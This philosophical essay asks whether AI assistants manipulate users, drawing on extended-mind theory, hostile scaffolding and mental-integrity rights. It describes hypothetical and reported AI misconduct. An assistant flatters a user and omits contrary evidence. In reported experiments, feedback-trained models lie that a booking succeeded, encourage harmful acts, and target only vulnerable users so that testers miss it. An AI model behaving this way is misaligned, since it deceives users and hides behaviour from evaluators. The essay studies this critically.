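Suppose that in June Ruth's colleague calls her opposition to the rent cap heartless, and she starts to wonder whether he has a point. That evening she asks her assistant. It finds one study of rent caps that supports her view and a larger, more careful one that counts against it. Ruth reads in the reply that few people have thought about housing as carefully as she has, and that her colleague probably felt out of his depth. The reply then accurately summarizes the study that supports her and omits the other. Ruth feels better, gives the reply a thumbs-up and stops wondering. The company that runs the assistant uses ratings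 like hers to train it.

### Three tests applied to one reply

Some philosophers hold that an influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's reason, changing what she thinks without giving her anything to weigh. The praise seems to work this way. It cheers Ruth up, and her colleague's remark then stops bothering her. But the study is a real reason for her view, and she reasons well from it. Her conclusion is badly supported because of what she didn't see. So this test counts the praise as manipulative but not the omission, which probably did more damage. The test is also too broad, since a friend's gentle tone can calm someone down without giving her a reason, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

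The test also gives an odd result if the assistant is part of Ruth's mind. Looking for evidence and choosing what to attend to are parts of reasoning, so if the assistant does them as part of her thinking, nothing bypassed her reason. Leaving out the second study was then her own lapse, like forgetting an awkward fact. On the embedded view, something outside her chose what she saw. A better test wouldn't require us to settle that dispute.

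Another proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. Ruth can see every word of the praise, but she can't see the second study, or how the company's training led to this reply. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, describes outputs that shape users' beliefs while seeming neutral or helpful, usually without disclosure. This test identifies the omission as manipulation, but disclosure may change very little. Warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop their opinions from moving towards its side. If Ruth's app displayed a notice that the assistant tends to agree with its users, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it might be just as strong. An honest reply could also fail the test, because nobody can fully explain why a language model produced one sentence and not another.

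A third test is based on indifference. On this view, a manipulator picks whatever influence works and doesn't care whether the other person ends up with good reasons. We can apply the test without knowing whether an assistant can care about anything, by asking whether its reply would have changed if the reasons had. If the assistant would still have praised Ruth and left out the second study had that study been conclusive, its reply did not depend on how good her reasons were. A bored accountant may not care about his clients, but his advice changes when tax law does, so he isn't manipulating them.

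A week of rain might make Ruth gloomy about the housing market, and rain is indifferent to her reasons, but it doesn't manipulate her. The indifference test should therefore also require that a process selected the influence for its effect on people, as happened with the praise. With that addition, indifference seems the best of these tests for AI. It explains what is wrong with both the praise and the omission, and researchers could check for it by varying the evidence and comparing the replies.

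It also removes the need to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything. Ward (2025) explains in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that to deceive someone is to intend to cause her to have a false belief, and that many researchers doubt language models could have mental states even in principle. If those researchers are right, no chatbot has ever deceived anyone in this sense, but the chatbot still steered Ruth and would have steered her the same way whatever the evidence.

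### Scaffolding that serves someone else

The three tests apply to a single reply, but Ruth has used her assistant for months. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett offer a way to assess a lasting arrangement like hers. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. Hanging a jacket on the bathroom door handle, for instance, makes it easier to remember to dress smartly in the morning. Philosophers have mostly discussed benign scaffolding like this, which serves the interests of the person doing the task.

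Scaffolding is hostile when it changes the demands of a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. Timms and Spurrett require the beneficiary to be "in the loop", meaning they have some influence over where the scaffolding is or how it works. A calendar that wastes its owner's time is bad scaffolding, but it isn't hostile if nobody gains or if a competitor just happens to get ahead. It would be hostile if the competitor had recommended it in the hope that it would waste the owner's time, and it did.

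They also distinguish shallow scaffolding from deep. The jacket is shallow because it is only a cue, while a month planner is deep because its layout replaces work the user would otherwise have to do. Someone could keep the same information on scraps of paper in a bag marked "April", but to find two free weekdays in a row they would have to go through the whole bag. On the planner, they can find them at a glance. The difference is one of degree, and either kind can be hostile. A shop's false "last day of sale" sign, for example, would be shallow and hostile.

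Timms and Spurrett regard deep scaffolding as a version of extended cognition, but they say that their subject is not where minds end. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection on the harm that scaffolding can do, also decline to take sides on constitution. They don't need to, because someone who holds the embedded view can agree that much of the cognitive work happens outside the person and that another party arranged it for its own benefit.

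### How a gambling machine misleads its player

Timms and Spurrett's main example of deep hostile scaffolding is the modern slot machine. They focus on one task, deciding whether to keep playing. A gambler may have come for fun and expect to lose some money, but each time she considers stopping, the casino gains if she continues.

The Liberty Bell machine of 1899 had three reels, each with ten stopping points. Anyone who watched the reels could judge roughly how likely a win was, and a bell that stopped one place away from the line really was a near miss. In later machines, an electronic random number generator determines the result before the reels stop, and the reels only display it. Suppose each reel shows ten stopping points and one bell. Judging by the reels, three bells should come up once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 plays. But if the generator picks from 64 numbers for each reel, and only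 one stands for the bell, the real chance is one in 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144.

According to the patent for this method, it is important that a machine be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has. Designers assign many of the losing numbers to the blanks on either side of a winning symbol, so the symbol often stops just above or below the line. Several studies found that these near misses make people play longer, although some researchers dispute this. Other machines have a button that stops the reels. The button doesn't affect the result, but people who use it play longer.

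Casinos also record each player's bets, wins, breaks and speed of play. One company used these records to estimate the "pain point" at which someone would give up, and sent a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before the player reached it. The best customers disliked the interruption, so casinos now send credits straight to the machine.

Ruth's assistant meets most of the criteria. Her task is to decide whether her colleague is right. Much of that work happens outside her, because the assistant searches, selects and summarises, and it makes her worse at the task by leaving out the better study. The company that built it is certainly involved. It is unclear whether the company gains by making her worse off, as Timms and Spurrett require. If Ruth would have kept her subscription with an honest assistant, the flattery earned the company nothing, and she just has a bad tool. To call the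 assistant hostile, we would need evidence that flattery keeps people subscribing.

### The cuckoo and the wrecker's chart

Clark has often compared the extended mind to a spider's web. He takes the example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that an animal's genes can have effects beyond its body, which he called the extended phenotype. But Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, points out that Dawkins wrote far more about parasites than about webs. A cuckoo chick, for example, gets a reed warbler to feed it by making rapid begging calls that may sound like a whole nest of chicks. Dawkins assumed that a manipulator must reach its victim's nervous system, either through the senses or from inside, as a drug does. Spurrett argues that if thinking extends into the world, a manipulator can also interfere with the part of the victim's thinking that happens there.

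Spurrett imagines a warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. If a cuckoo chick pushed a marker out whenever it saw two, the warbler would never count three and would keep feeding it. Some real jumping spiders hunt other spiders by sending false vibrations through their prey's webs. For a human case, Spurrett imagines a community that lives by plundering wrecked ships and distributes sea charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks.

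On the embedded view, such a chart is only misleading evidence, but the same ships run aground. The more the captains rely on the chart, the more exposed they are. Spurrett is right that people whose thinking depends on outside things give others more to tamper with, but this is true whether or not those things are parts of their minds. He adds that the harm may be greater if the thing is part of who a person is. That matters more for the person's rights than for how easily others can exploit them.

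Kim Sterelny had already warned that outside resources lie in contested space, where agents with competing interests can tamper with them. An enemy could rewrite Otto's notebook, for example. But Sterelny thought this danger was mostly limited to high-stakes dealings between two parties. Someone who forged an underground railway map couldn't know who would read it, and with so many copies around, the forgery would be unlikely to fool its target. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole building and watches every player, and that an app can have similar control on a phone.

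Millions of people use the same underground map, and a passenger who doubts the copy in the station can check it against the one on the train. Millions also use the same chatbot model, but each sees different replies. Nobody but Ruth has a copy of the summary of her views, so nobody else will notice if it changes.

Spurrett predicts that a method of manipulation will probably occur if it benefits its producer on balance and some process of selection can discover it. Natural selection needs many generations to discover such a method, but a company can test different versions of a product on some of its users, and a learning system can discover how to "pick our locks" while people use it.

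### Are AI companions hostile?

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, apply the idea to chatbots that people use as friends. They argue that these chatbots make users addictively dependent, and that users risk losing social and moral skills and the motivation to seek out other people. They call the chatbots hostile as well as harmful because the companies that develop and refine them profit from users' loneliness.

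The companies are clearly part of the loop, but it is much less certain that companions undermine their users' interests. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes mixed results. In a large study of Japanese adults, people who used companions tended to report greater well-being, and the link was strongest among the very lonely. Other studies link lower well-being to intensive use, confiding a lot in the chatbot and having little support from other people. None of these associations shows what the chatbot caused. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, suggests always asking "Compared to what?" An evening with a companion may be better than an evening alone but worse than going out with friends.

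*Against frictionless AI* counts relief from loneliness as real progress, but compares loneliness to hunger or pain, which push people to act on a problem. Someone whose AI companion takes the feeling away each night may be less likely to call a friend.

There is a related disagreement about chatbots that imitate the dead. *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age* describes them as scaffolds for the emotions of the bereaved and discusses their promise and dangers. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) accepts this description but draws a gloomier conclusion. Classifying a chatbot as a scaffold evidently doesn't settle whose interests it serves.

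Because Timms and Spurrett define hostility relative to a person and a task, the same companion app could be hostile to one user and benign to another. The general claim about AI friends therefore goes further than the evidence, and a narrower one would be easier to defend. Like the gambler, someone talking to a companion sometimes has to decide whether to stop for the night. If a company designs the companion to plead with her to stay, and earns more the longer she stays, the app is hostile with respect to that decision, even if she is less lonely overall.

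### The dilemma of trust

Clark counts a resource as part of someone's mind only if they accept its output automatically, so an assistant is a better candidate for a careless user than for one who checks its answers. But people check to protect themselves from being misled. If Ruth trusts her assistant enough for it to become part of her mind, she has no defence if someone tampers with it.

A defender of the extended mind can accept this, because it is consistent with the thesis that an extended mind may be dangerous to have. But the danger is a reason to ask who controls the result before treating Clark's conditions as a design goal. The trust they require can also come from clever engineering. Slot machine makers spent years making their handles feel as if they were loading real springs, and filed patents on how to do it.

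A better reply is that trust can be earned and then revised. Inga doesn't check her memory every time she uses it, but if she walked to 53rd Street and found no museum, she would trust it less. Ruth might check a dozen of the assistant's summaries, find them accurate, and accept later ones without thinking, but still be ready to stop if she found a bad one. Clark's condition is about how she treats a summary when she uses it, so it allows this kind of trust.

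This answers much of the worry, but only when people notice the mistakes. Otto would soon discover a wrong address, but Ruth may never learn about the study that the assistant left out. Even frequent evidence of a mistake may not be enough to correct it. Gamblers repeatedly lose money on machines that mislead them about the odds, and many keep playing.

The wrecker's chart is a harder case. A captain who had tested it on a hundred voyages along other coasts would have very good reason to trust it, and would still hit the rocks. A good record protects people from a source that is often wrong, but not from one that is wrong rarely and deliberately. It is also weak evidence about a source that has since changed. If the company updates the model in May, Ruth's checks in spring tested the earlier version.

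The dilemma is worse for Ruth than for Inga because other people have access to what Ruth trusts, whereas no company can rewrite Inga's memory overnight or earn money from its mistakes. Inga's memory may still mislead her, since people's memories often flatter them and she can't check her own independently. Spurrett even includes parts of a person among the possible manipulators, because they may pursue goals that conflict with the person's overall interests.

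The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worried similarly that someone might use personalised AI advisers "to manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that an adviser which followed his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties. That may be so, but a user would still need some way to tell whether her adviser follows the design. That would mean checking the provider instead of the answers, which could be enough to protect her if someone competent did it for her.

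### Manipulation that nobody planned

The assistant could flatter Ruth even if nobody at her company wanted it to. In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the score is the user's approval, anything that raises approval becomes more likely, including lies and flattery.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and started again. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

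- When users talked about a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence, and approved of replies that supported it, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for example, about the weather in New York.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
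- When users revealed a political opinion, the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme it was.

In a further experiment with the conversations about temptation, the researchers made most of the users sensible and only a few easily led. Even when just 2% were easily led, the model learned to recognise them from background information. It encouraged only them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Someone who tested it with ordinary users would probably have found nothing wrong, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing either. The wrecker's chart had the same pattern, but someone had deliberately drawn its rocks in the wrong place.

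The researchers also let the trained models reason in text that users couldn't see. Some of this reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but more often it gave distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. In both cases, the replies depended on who would approve of them rather than on what was good for the person, so they were manipulative by the indifference test.

The researchers admit that feedback from their simulated users doesn't represent real people's feedback in every setting. They argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. This is more plausible now that Sharma and colleagues have found real Claude users approving of potentially harmful conversations.

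Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. *How a world of companion bots could erode our conscience* quotes a reply that ranked one user "among the most intellectually vibrant" people the chatbot had ever interacted with. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users noticed the flattery because it was crude and everyone got it, and they would have been much less likely to notice it if it had reached only 2% of them.

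### Ten evenings with a flatterer

Training on approval has a further problem when the AI can change what people approve of. Suppose Ruth is preparing to speak at residents' meetings. On ten evenings she asks the assistant to comment on a draft, and she rates its comments out of 10.

Honest comments are useful but a little deflating, and she gives them 6 every time. Flattery annoys her at first because she wanted criticism, so she gives it 4. But she gets used to praise and comes to want it, and from the second evening onwards she gives it 8. By her original standards, flattery is worth only 3 an evening. Her first rating was a point higher because she didn't know which faults the assistant had left out.

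| Comments | First evening | Each later evening | Total of her ratings | Total by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Flattering | 4 | 8 | 4 + 9 × 8 = 76 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

A system that maximises Ruth's ratings will flatter her, because she rates flattery at 76 and honesty at 60. By her original standards, honesty is still worth 60 but flattery only 30, so a system that maximises value by those standards will be honest with her. Neither system is mistaken about Ruth. They treat her differently because they use different standards.

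Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the general form of the problem. Let θₜ be a person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R be the value of what happens as judged from a given state. A system can maximise either of these sums:

real-time: R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

initial: R(θ₀) + R(θ₀) + R(θ₀) + …

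The real-time sum adds up how the person judges each step when it happens. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising this sum. The initial sum adds up how she would have judged each step at the start.

Their example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He would hate the first one, which counts as −100, but after that he is a convert, and each further one counts as +100. Over ten steps, the real-time sum is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, whereas by his original standards the total is −1,000. If leaving him alone counts as 0, converting him gives a higher real-time sum with more than two steps. Flattering Ruth also scores higher given enough time. Honesty scores higher over one evening, by 6 to 4, the totals are equal at 12 over two, and flattery is ahead from the third evening.

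Training systems to look only one step ahead would help Ruth, but Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. In the experiments with simulated users, the models learned to manipulate even though the conversations were only one or two exchanges long.

Holding the assistant to her original standards would also protect Ruth, but the same approach can harm other users. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what its user, Charlie, wants. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he was about to question them. Bob has the same problem if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI. The paper calls this reward lock-in. It compares eight possible objectives and finds that each one either leads to influence people wouldn't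 want or makes the AI so cautious that in many cases it would do nothing.

We can't tell from the ratings alone which standard is right. Suppose Ruth had at first wanted only praise and rated honest criticism 4 on the first evening, but had later come to rate it 8. Her ratings would be the same as those for flattery, but we would say that the assistant had taught her something. The cases differ in how she changed, because criticism that points out a weak argument gives her a reason she can examine, whereas the flattery would have been the same however bad the speech was. To tell which happened, someone has to read the comments and the speeches as well as the ratings.

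On the extended mind thesis, a list in Ruth's assistant that ranks twelve budget proposals could partly constitute her preference. A system that aims to satisfy her preferences could then succeed by editing the list, without persuading her of anything. On the embedded view, the edited list would be a false record, and the system would have failed to give her what she wants. A defender of extension can avoid counting the edit as a success by requiring Ruth to endorse any change before it counts as hers. But the system might learn to get that endorsement the way it got its ratings, and after ten evenings of praise she might well give it.

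## Do a person's rights depend on where the mind ends?

Operating on Inga while she slept to change her memory of the museum's address would be a serious wrong, even if it did her no other harm. Changing the address in Otto's notebook would seem to be a nasty trick. But if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it is hard to see why one act would be so much worse than the other. Clark and Chalmers noted in their original paper that interfering with a person's surroundings can matter as much morally as interfering with the person.

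Companies change AI assistants far more often than anyone tampers with a notebook, and sometimes withdraw them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It would therefore matter a good deal if users had the same rights over their assistants as over their own memories.

### Ethical parity

*Neuroethics and the extended mind* (Levy, 2011) treats the location of the mind as a central issue in neuroethics, the study of moral questions about the brain and interventions in it. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) quotes the strong version of Levy's ethical parity principle, which holds that because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external props a person uses for thinking is morally on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal.

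Altering such a prop therefore requires as strong a justification as a surgeon would need to make the same change in the brain. The principle doesn't determine how strong that justification must be. Someone who thinks people may edit each other's notes fairly freely could use it to argue that we worry too much about altering brains. Philosophers who apply it to phones and AI usually argue instead that we are right to protect brains strongly and should protect some devices as strongly.

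Other things are often not equal. Brain surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and it infringes a person's rights over her body whatever it does to her mind. Critics whom Tesink and colleagues cite point out that things outside the head are easier to replace. If Otto has a copy of his notebook, he loses little when someone tears out a page, whereas Inga can't keep a copy of her memory. But this shows only that altering a notebook usually does less harm. If someone burned the copy too, the difference in harm would largely disappear.

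On a weaker principle, altering an outside resource is wrong insofar as the reasons that make it wrong to alter someone's brain also apply to that resource. Someone who holds the embedded view could accept this principle because it doesn't mention where the mind is located.

### Assault and freedom of thought

In 2016 J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos asked whether having one's computer compromised is a personal assault. They argued for widening the legal concept of assault to include intentional harm to devices integrated closely enough with a person's mind. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink report in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that, on this view, deliberately destroying a phone integrated in this way could be as abhorrent as injuring its owner's brain.

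Defenders of the embedded view can reply that the law already protects property. That reply works for Otto, who owns his notebook, but not for Ruth. Her summary is on a server that probably belongs to the company or to another firm, so the company doesn't damage her property by editing it. Contracts and data-protection law may give her some claim, but a law that treated the edit as assault would give her one no matter who owned the server. This is the proposal's main practical attraction for users of AI assistants.

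The proposal covers only intentional harm, though. A company that rewrites Ruth's summary because it thinks the new version is better has not assaulted her in this sense. Carter, in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, proposes a condition that can cover well-meant changes too. Someone violates a person's freedom of thought if he causes her either

- to acquire a belief, desire or similar attitude that is not autonomous, or
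- to lose an autonomous one in a way that bypasses her ability to think and decide.

An attitude is not autonomous if she acquired it without using that ability and can't easily give it up or weaken it. Carter presents all this as a sufficient condition for a violation, not a definition of one.

Carter imagines that Otto has replaced his notebook with a brain implant that keeps his calendar online. A software update adds public holidays to the calendar without his knowledge. Carter counts this as a violation because Otto has acquired beliefs without using any of his faculties. In a variation, Otto agrees to a larger update but has too little time to find out what it will add, and soon he can't tell his own plans from the software's suggestions. Another update deletes details that an algorithm classes as unimportant, such as the weather on a certain day.

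The holiday example is not convincing. Otto could presumably drop a holiday from his plans as soon as he noticed it, so the new belief probably does not meet Carter's requirement of being hard to give up. The deletions fit better, because the condition has no such requirement for lost attitudes.

The software update that reversed Ruth's summary in May probably gave her no new belief. But if the old summary was one of her autonomous beliefs, she lost that belief without any chance to object, which is enough to violate her freedom of thought under Carter's condition.

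### A right that grows

Mental integrity is a person's interest in not having her mind interfered with unless she consents. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", and Article 17 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects the same thing. Tesink and colleagues also find protection for it in Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. None of these documents defines mental integrity, and courts have not clearly established how far the right extends.

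Most of the scholars who want to recognise or strengthen the right are responding to technology that acts on the brain. Tesink and colleagues think these scholars usually assume, without arguing for it, that the mind is in the brain. They ask what would follow if it were not, though they don't claim that the extended mind thesis is true. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever else the right forbids, it forbids intentionally altering someone's mental states, without her consent, by physically altering what realises them.
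2. If the extended mind thesis is true, things outside the body can realise mental states.
3. So altering those things can infringe the right, just as altering the brain can.

In their example, Otto has just said that he wants to visit the museum when someone rips the page with its address out of his notebook. On the extended view, this could infringe his right to mental integrity.

Tesink and colleagues restrict their argument to physical changes because philosophers disagree about whether nudges, hypnosis or other psychological influences ever infringe the right. The argument therefore covers the company's edits to a file that Ruth may never open, but not the evening conversations, which probably change her more. Someone whose main worry is that AI shapes people's values would get little help from this wider right.

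The right to mental integrity would still be much wider. Tesink and colleagues conclude that brain implants would no longer be a uniquely serious threat to mental integrity, because tampering with a smartphone could infringe it too. Imprisonment could also infringe it, even if the prisoner felt no worse, because it separates people from phones and other things that may be parts of their minds.

The right might also protect technology. Tesink and colleagues describe Patient R, a woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of coming seizures. She felt that it had given her new abilities that she could not separate from the device. After several years, the manufacturer made her have it removed for financial reasons, and she was still suffering emotionally years later. If her mind was entirely in her brain, the removal may have infringed her right because of the anguish it caused. If the implant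 had become part of her mind, removing it was itself an infringement, and the anguish made it more serious.

The boundary makes the clearest difference to a person's rights when a change to an outside resource has no further effects on her. On the embedded view, the change affects her mind only through such effects, but on the extended view it can infringe her right without them. Suppose the company deletes Ruth's summary in May and she never thinks about rents again. Hardly anyone would call that serious, but many people would object if someone erased an equally useless memory from Inga's brain.

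### Less protection for what is outside

The right to mental integrity may cover only some mental processes. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, argues that the processes most relevant to mental integrity are conscious ones that belong to the person as a whole. The best-known version of the extended mind thesis places only unconscious processes and states outside the head, such as beliefs the person isn't currently thinking about. Buller concludes that even if the thesis is true, the threat from neurotechnology may be quite modest.

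But Inga's belief about the museum is also unconscious while she sleeps, and changing it then would still be serious. Buller could answer that this is because the changed belief will mislead her when she wakes and plans her day. That seems right, but an altered summary misleads Ruth in the same way when she reads it in June. If the effects on conscious thought are what matter, changing a stored record can do as much damage as changing a stored memory.

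Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, accepts that the right can cover devices but worries about those that manipulate their users. Cassinadri's solution has two layers. The stronger layer protects the person as a living organism, including from a device that has become part of her mind. The weaker layer protects the device from outsiders who would alter how it works. A device is protected only because of the person it is connected to, so manipulating her undermines the case for protecting it.

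On this account, an interference violates mental integrity if it significantly influences someone's mind in a way that bypasses her reasoning, without her informed consent, and causes mental harm, which can be suffering or the loss of an ability. The same interference without the harm violates only cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mind. Cassinadri borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which one manipulator makes a man, Lucien, gloomy while he is dreaming and another then makes him less gloomy. Both interfere with Lucien's cognitive liberty, but only the first violates his mental integrity.

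Cassinadri also doesn't think that every device that becomes part of someone's mind deserves protection. Another woman in Patient R's trial had the same kind of implant, but it made her feel constantly sick and unable to control what she was going to do. She met the conditions that Tesink and colleagues had used to argue that R's implant was part of R's mind. Cassinadri therefore adds that, to be protected, a device must extend the person's *self*, which requires the person to experience it as part of themselves and be able to reflect on whether it serves their aims and fits their values.

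### The change in May

Suppose Ruth has come to rely on her assistant for most of her political opinions, and the company's unannounced update in May both reverses her stored summary and makes the assistant's new answers favour rent caps. In June she reads the summary, mistakes it for her own earlier conclusion, and tells her colleague that she supports the cap.

On the extended view, if the March summary was one of her beliefs, the company interfered with her mind when it edited the file in May. It should have had the same kind of justification as for altering her memory, normally her consent. Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, who proposed the idea of AI extenders, draw this conclusion for such systems in general. Clowes and colleagues quote them as saying that manufacturers should not update or discontinue an extender, or access its data, without informed consent.

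Even on the extended mind view, her strongest complaint is about the summary, because the assistant's judgments about plans she had never considered were not yet her beliefs.

On the embedded view, the company did nothing to Ruth's mind until June, when it misled her, as a secretary would by secretly rewriting the minutes of a meeting. That is also a serious complaint, and it doesn't depend on any theory of where beliefs are. But if the company had noticed its mistake and restored the old text before she opened the app, then on the embedded view it would have exposed her to a risk without interfering with her thinking. On the extended view, it would have interfered with her mind for the weeks when the text was changed.

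Under layered protection, the weaker layer covers what the company did in May, when it altered something that may have been part of Ruth's extended mind, and the stronger layer covers the false summary's effect on her own thinking in June. Whether either violated her mental integrity depends on how significant the change was and what harm it did. A change to one opinion about rents may not be enough, and Cassinadri admits that there is no clear threshold. Secretly reversing all her political conclusions would be a much stronger case.

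### A change for the better

Now suppose the company finds that its assistant has been flattering people and leaving out evidence, and retrains the model to stop this. It also adds to Ruth's file the larger study she never saw, and rewrites her summary to say that the evidence on rent caps is mixed. Again it tells nobody. Ruth might well have refused if asked, because she liked the assistant as it was.

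If the assistant is part of her mind, the company has interfered with her mind to improve it. We would not normally let a doctor secretly drug a competent adult to correct her opinion, even if the opinion was mistaken. Ethical parity seems to require the same restraint from the company. An infringement can be justified, for example to prevent great harm, but correcting a one-sided view of rent caps is not that urgent.

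Clowes and colleagues discuss a case that suggests a more lenient answer. A woman wears a display that gives her information about women's basketball, and the manufacturer finds a bug that makes some of it incorrect. If the display is part of her mind, fixing the bug changes her beliefs. Clowes and colleagues find it hard to see what she could object to, since she expects the information to be correct, and leaving the bug in place might be just as wrong. They also doubt that telling her would make much difference, and point out that the manufacturer would have to know who she is to contact her.

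The basketball fan and the manufacturer agree on what counts as a correct score, so she has in effect accepted corrections in advance. Ruth and the company haven't agreed on how to weigh two studies of rent caps, or on what to conclude from them. An app can notify a user the next time she opens it, even if the company doesn't know who she is. Notifying Ruth would make a difference, because she could read the larger study and decide what she thinks of it.

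Carter's condition protects only autonomous attitudes from erasure, so it would excuse the company if Ruth's opinion had come from flattery that bypassed her judgment and she could not easily give it up. But she had also reasoned from a real study, so the company would have to decide how much of her opinion was her own work. Few people would want a company to make that decision about them in secret.

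On the embedded view, the two halves of the update differ morally. Retraining the model repairs a bad tool, which the company may have a duty to do. Rewriting the summary is still wrong, because the new summary attributes to Ruth a conclusion she never reached, even if that conclusion is better than hers. So well-meant tampering can also be wrong on the embedded view, but as a kind of dishonesty rather than an invasion of her mind.

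On the layered view, the stronger layer protects Ruth from her own assistant, so the company may stop the flattery. The assistant may not qualify for protection anyway. Ruth might feel it is part of her, but she can't judge how well it serves her aims when she doesn't know what it leaves out. But the same is true of most people who use a commercial chatbot, so if Cassinadri's conditions are strict, the weaker layer will protect very few assistants, and the layered view will give much the same results as the embedded one. If the conditions are lax, a company could call almost any change a defence of its users, including the one it made in May.

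Consent can't be required for every update either. Clowes and colleagues mention updates that protect people from hackers or keep an app working when something it relies on changes. In Ruth's case, though, the company could have retrained the model, left the summary she had accepted unchanged, and shown her the missing study with an explanation of why she hadn't seen it before. That would have been less intrusive than a secret revision and much easier to justify under all three views.

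### Can moral reasons settle the boundary?

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza think moral reasons can help decide between the extended and embedded views. According to Cassinadri's *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems* (2022), they favour the extended view because it is more progressive and inclusive. Two of the arguments Cassinadri criticises appeal to better protection and better treatment. On this approach, if people would treat Otto with more respect once they regarded his notebook as part of him, they have a reason to regard it that way.

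But a reason to treat something as true is not evidence that it is true. Courts treat companies as persons for some purposes, and that doesn't show that companies have minds. Moral arguments can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who is sure that a company doesn't need each user's permission to stop its chatbot from flattering them could conclude that the chatbot was never part of the users' minds.

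Cassinadri's own objection is that the extended mind thesis has no moral content by itself. Any moral conclusion drawn from it depends on further assumptions. We can also assess how much an outside resource matters to someone without first deciding whether it influences her mind or is part of it.

An example from Clowes and colleagues supports this, although they use it to suggest that the choice of view matters. Janet recruits staff with an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. They think attention falls on the system's developer on the embedded view, because Janet was using an opaque tool. On the extended view, the system is part of the mind she decides with, so she seems responsible for its decisions, just as an architect deserves credit for what she designs with software.

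Neither conclusion follows without further assumptions. If the system is only a tool, Janet may still be to blame for relying on it without checking, as a driver may be for never testing her brakes. If it is part of her mind, the developer may still be to blame for making that part biased, as a surgeon would be for implanting a prejudice in her brain. To assign blame, we need to know who could have discovered the bias and who had a duty to look for it. A company shouldn't escape blame for its assistant's omissions by arguing that the assistant was part of Ruth and so the omissions were hers.

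Farina and Lavazza could reply that nearly everyone accepts many of the further assumptions. Most people agree that nobody should alter another person's mind without her consent. If the extended mind thesis is also true, a company may need consent to edit a file. This is a good reply to the claim that the thesis makes no moral difference. But it doesn't show that the thesis is true, because someone who dislikes the result can just as easily reject the thesis.

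Clowes and colleagues ask whether we should protect Otto's notebook as part of him if counting it that way helps us make sense of him as a coherent agent. Here the case for extension rests on how well it explains Otto, and the moral conclusion follows from it. That order is more convincing, but it is still open to Rupert's argument that the embedded view explains people like Otto just as well.

### Can we do without the boundary?

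Bye and Kuhlmann argued in August 2026 that we need not settle where coupling ends and constitution begins. Even if an AI system is only scaffolding, they say, systematically disrupting an environment in which someone is reasoning requires a justification, and the more the disruption severs, the stronger that justification must be. They appeal to cognitive liberty, and they are thinking mainly of restrictions meant to protect users, such as a provider switching to a different model after flagging a conversation as sensitive.

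This view has merit. A landlord needs a good reason to remove the lift from a building where a tenant uses a wheelchair, whether or not the lift counts as part of her body. Similarly, on the embedded view, Ruth has a complaint when the company falsifies her summary.

Clowes and colleagues raise a practical problem that further supports this view. If a company had to respect only those files that are part of someone's mind, it would have to find out how often each user consults a file, how far she trusts it and whether she checks its accuracy. The company would then have to monitor how people think in order to protect their minds. A rule that covered all personal records of a certain kind would avoid this.

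But as it stands, the claim covers too much. If Ruth has relied on her uncle for years, he may badly disrupt her reasoning when he changes his mind about rent caps, but he owes her no justification. A newspaper is also free to change its editorial line. Clowes and colleagues make a similar point about people who are part of each other's extended minds. If nobody could change such a mind without consent, neither partner could freely change their own opinions. A related objection to the right to mental integrity itself is that we are not generally obliged to leave each other's minds alone. Aas responds to this objection in *In defence of mental integrity*, and also to the objection that more familiar rights already provide the same protection.

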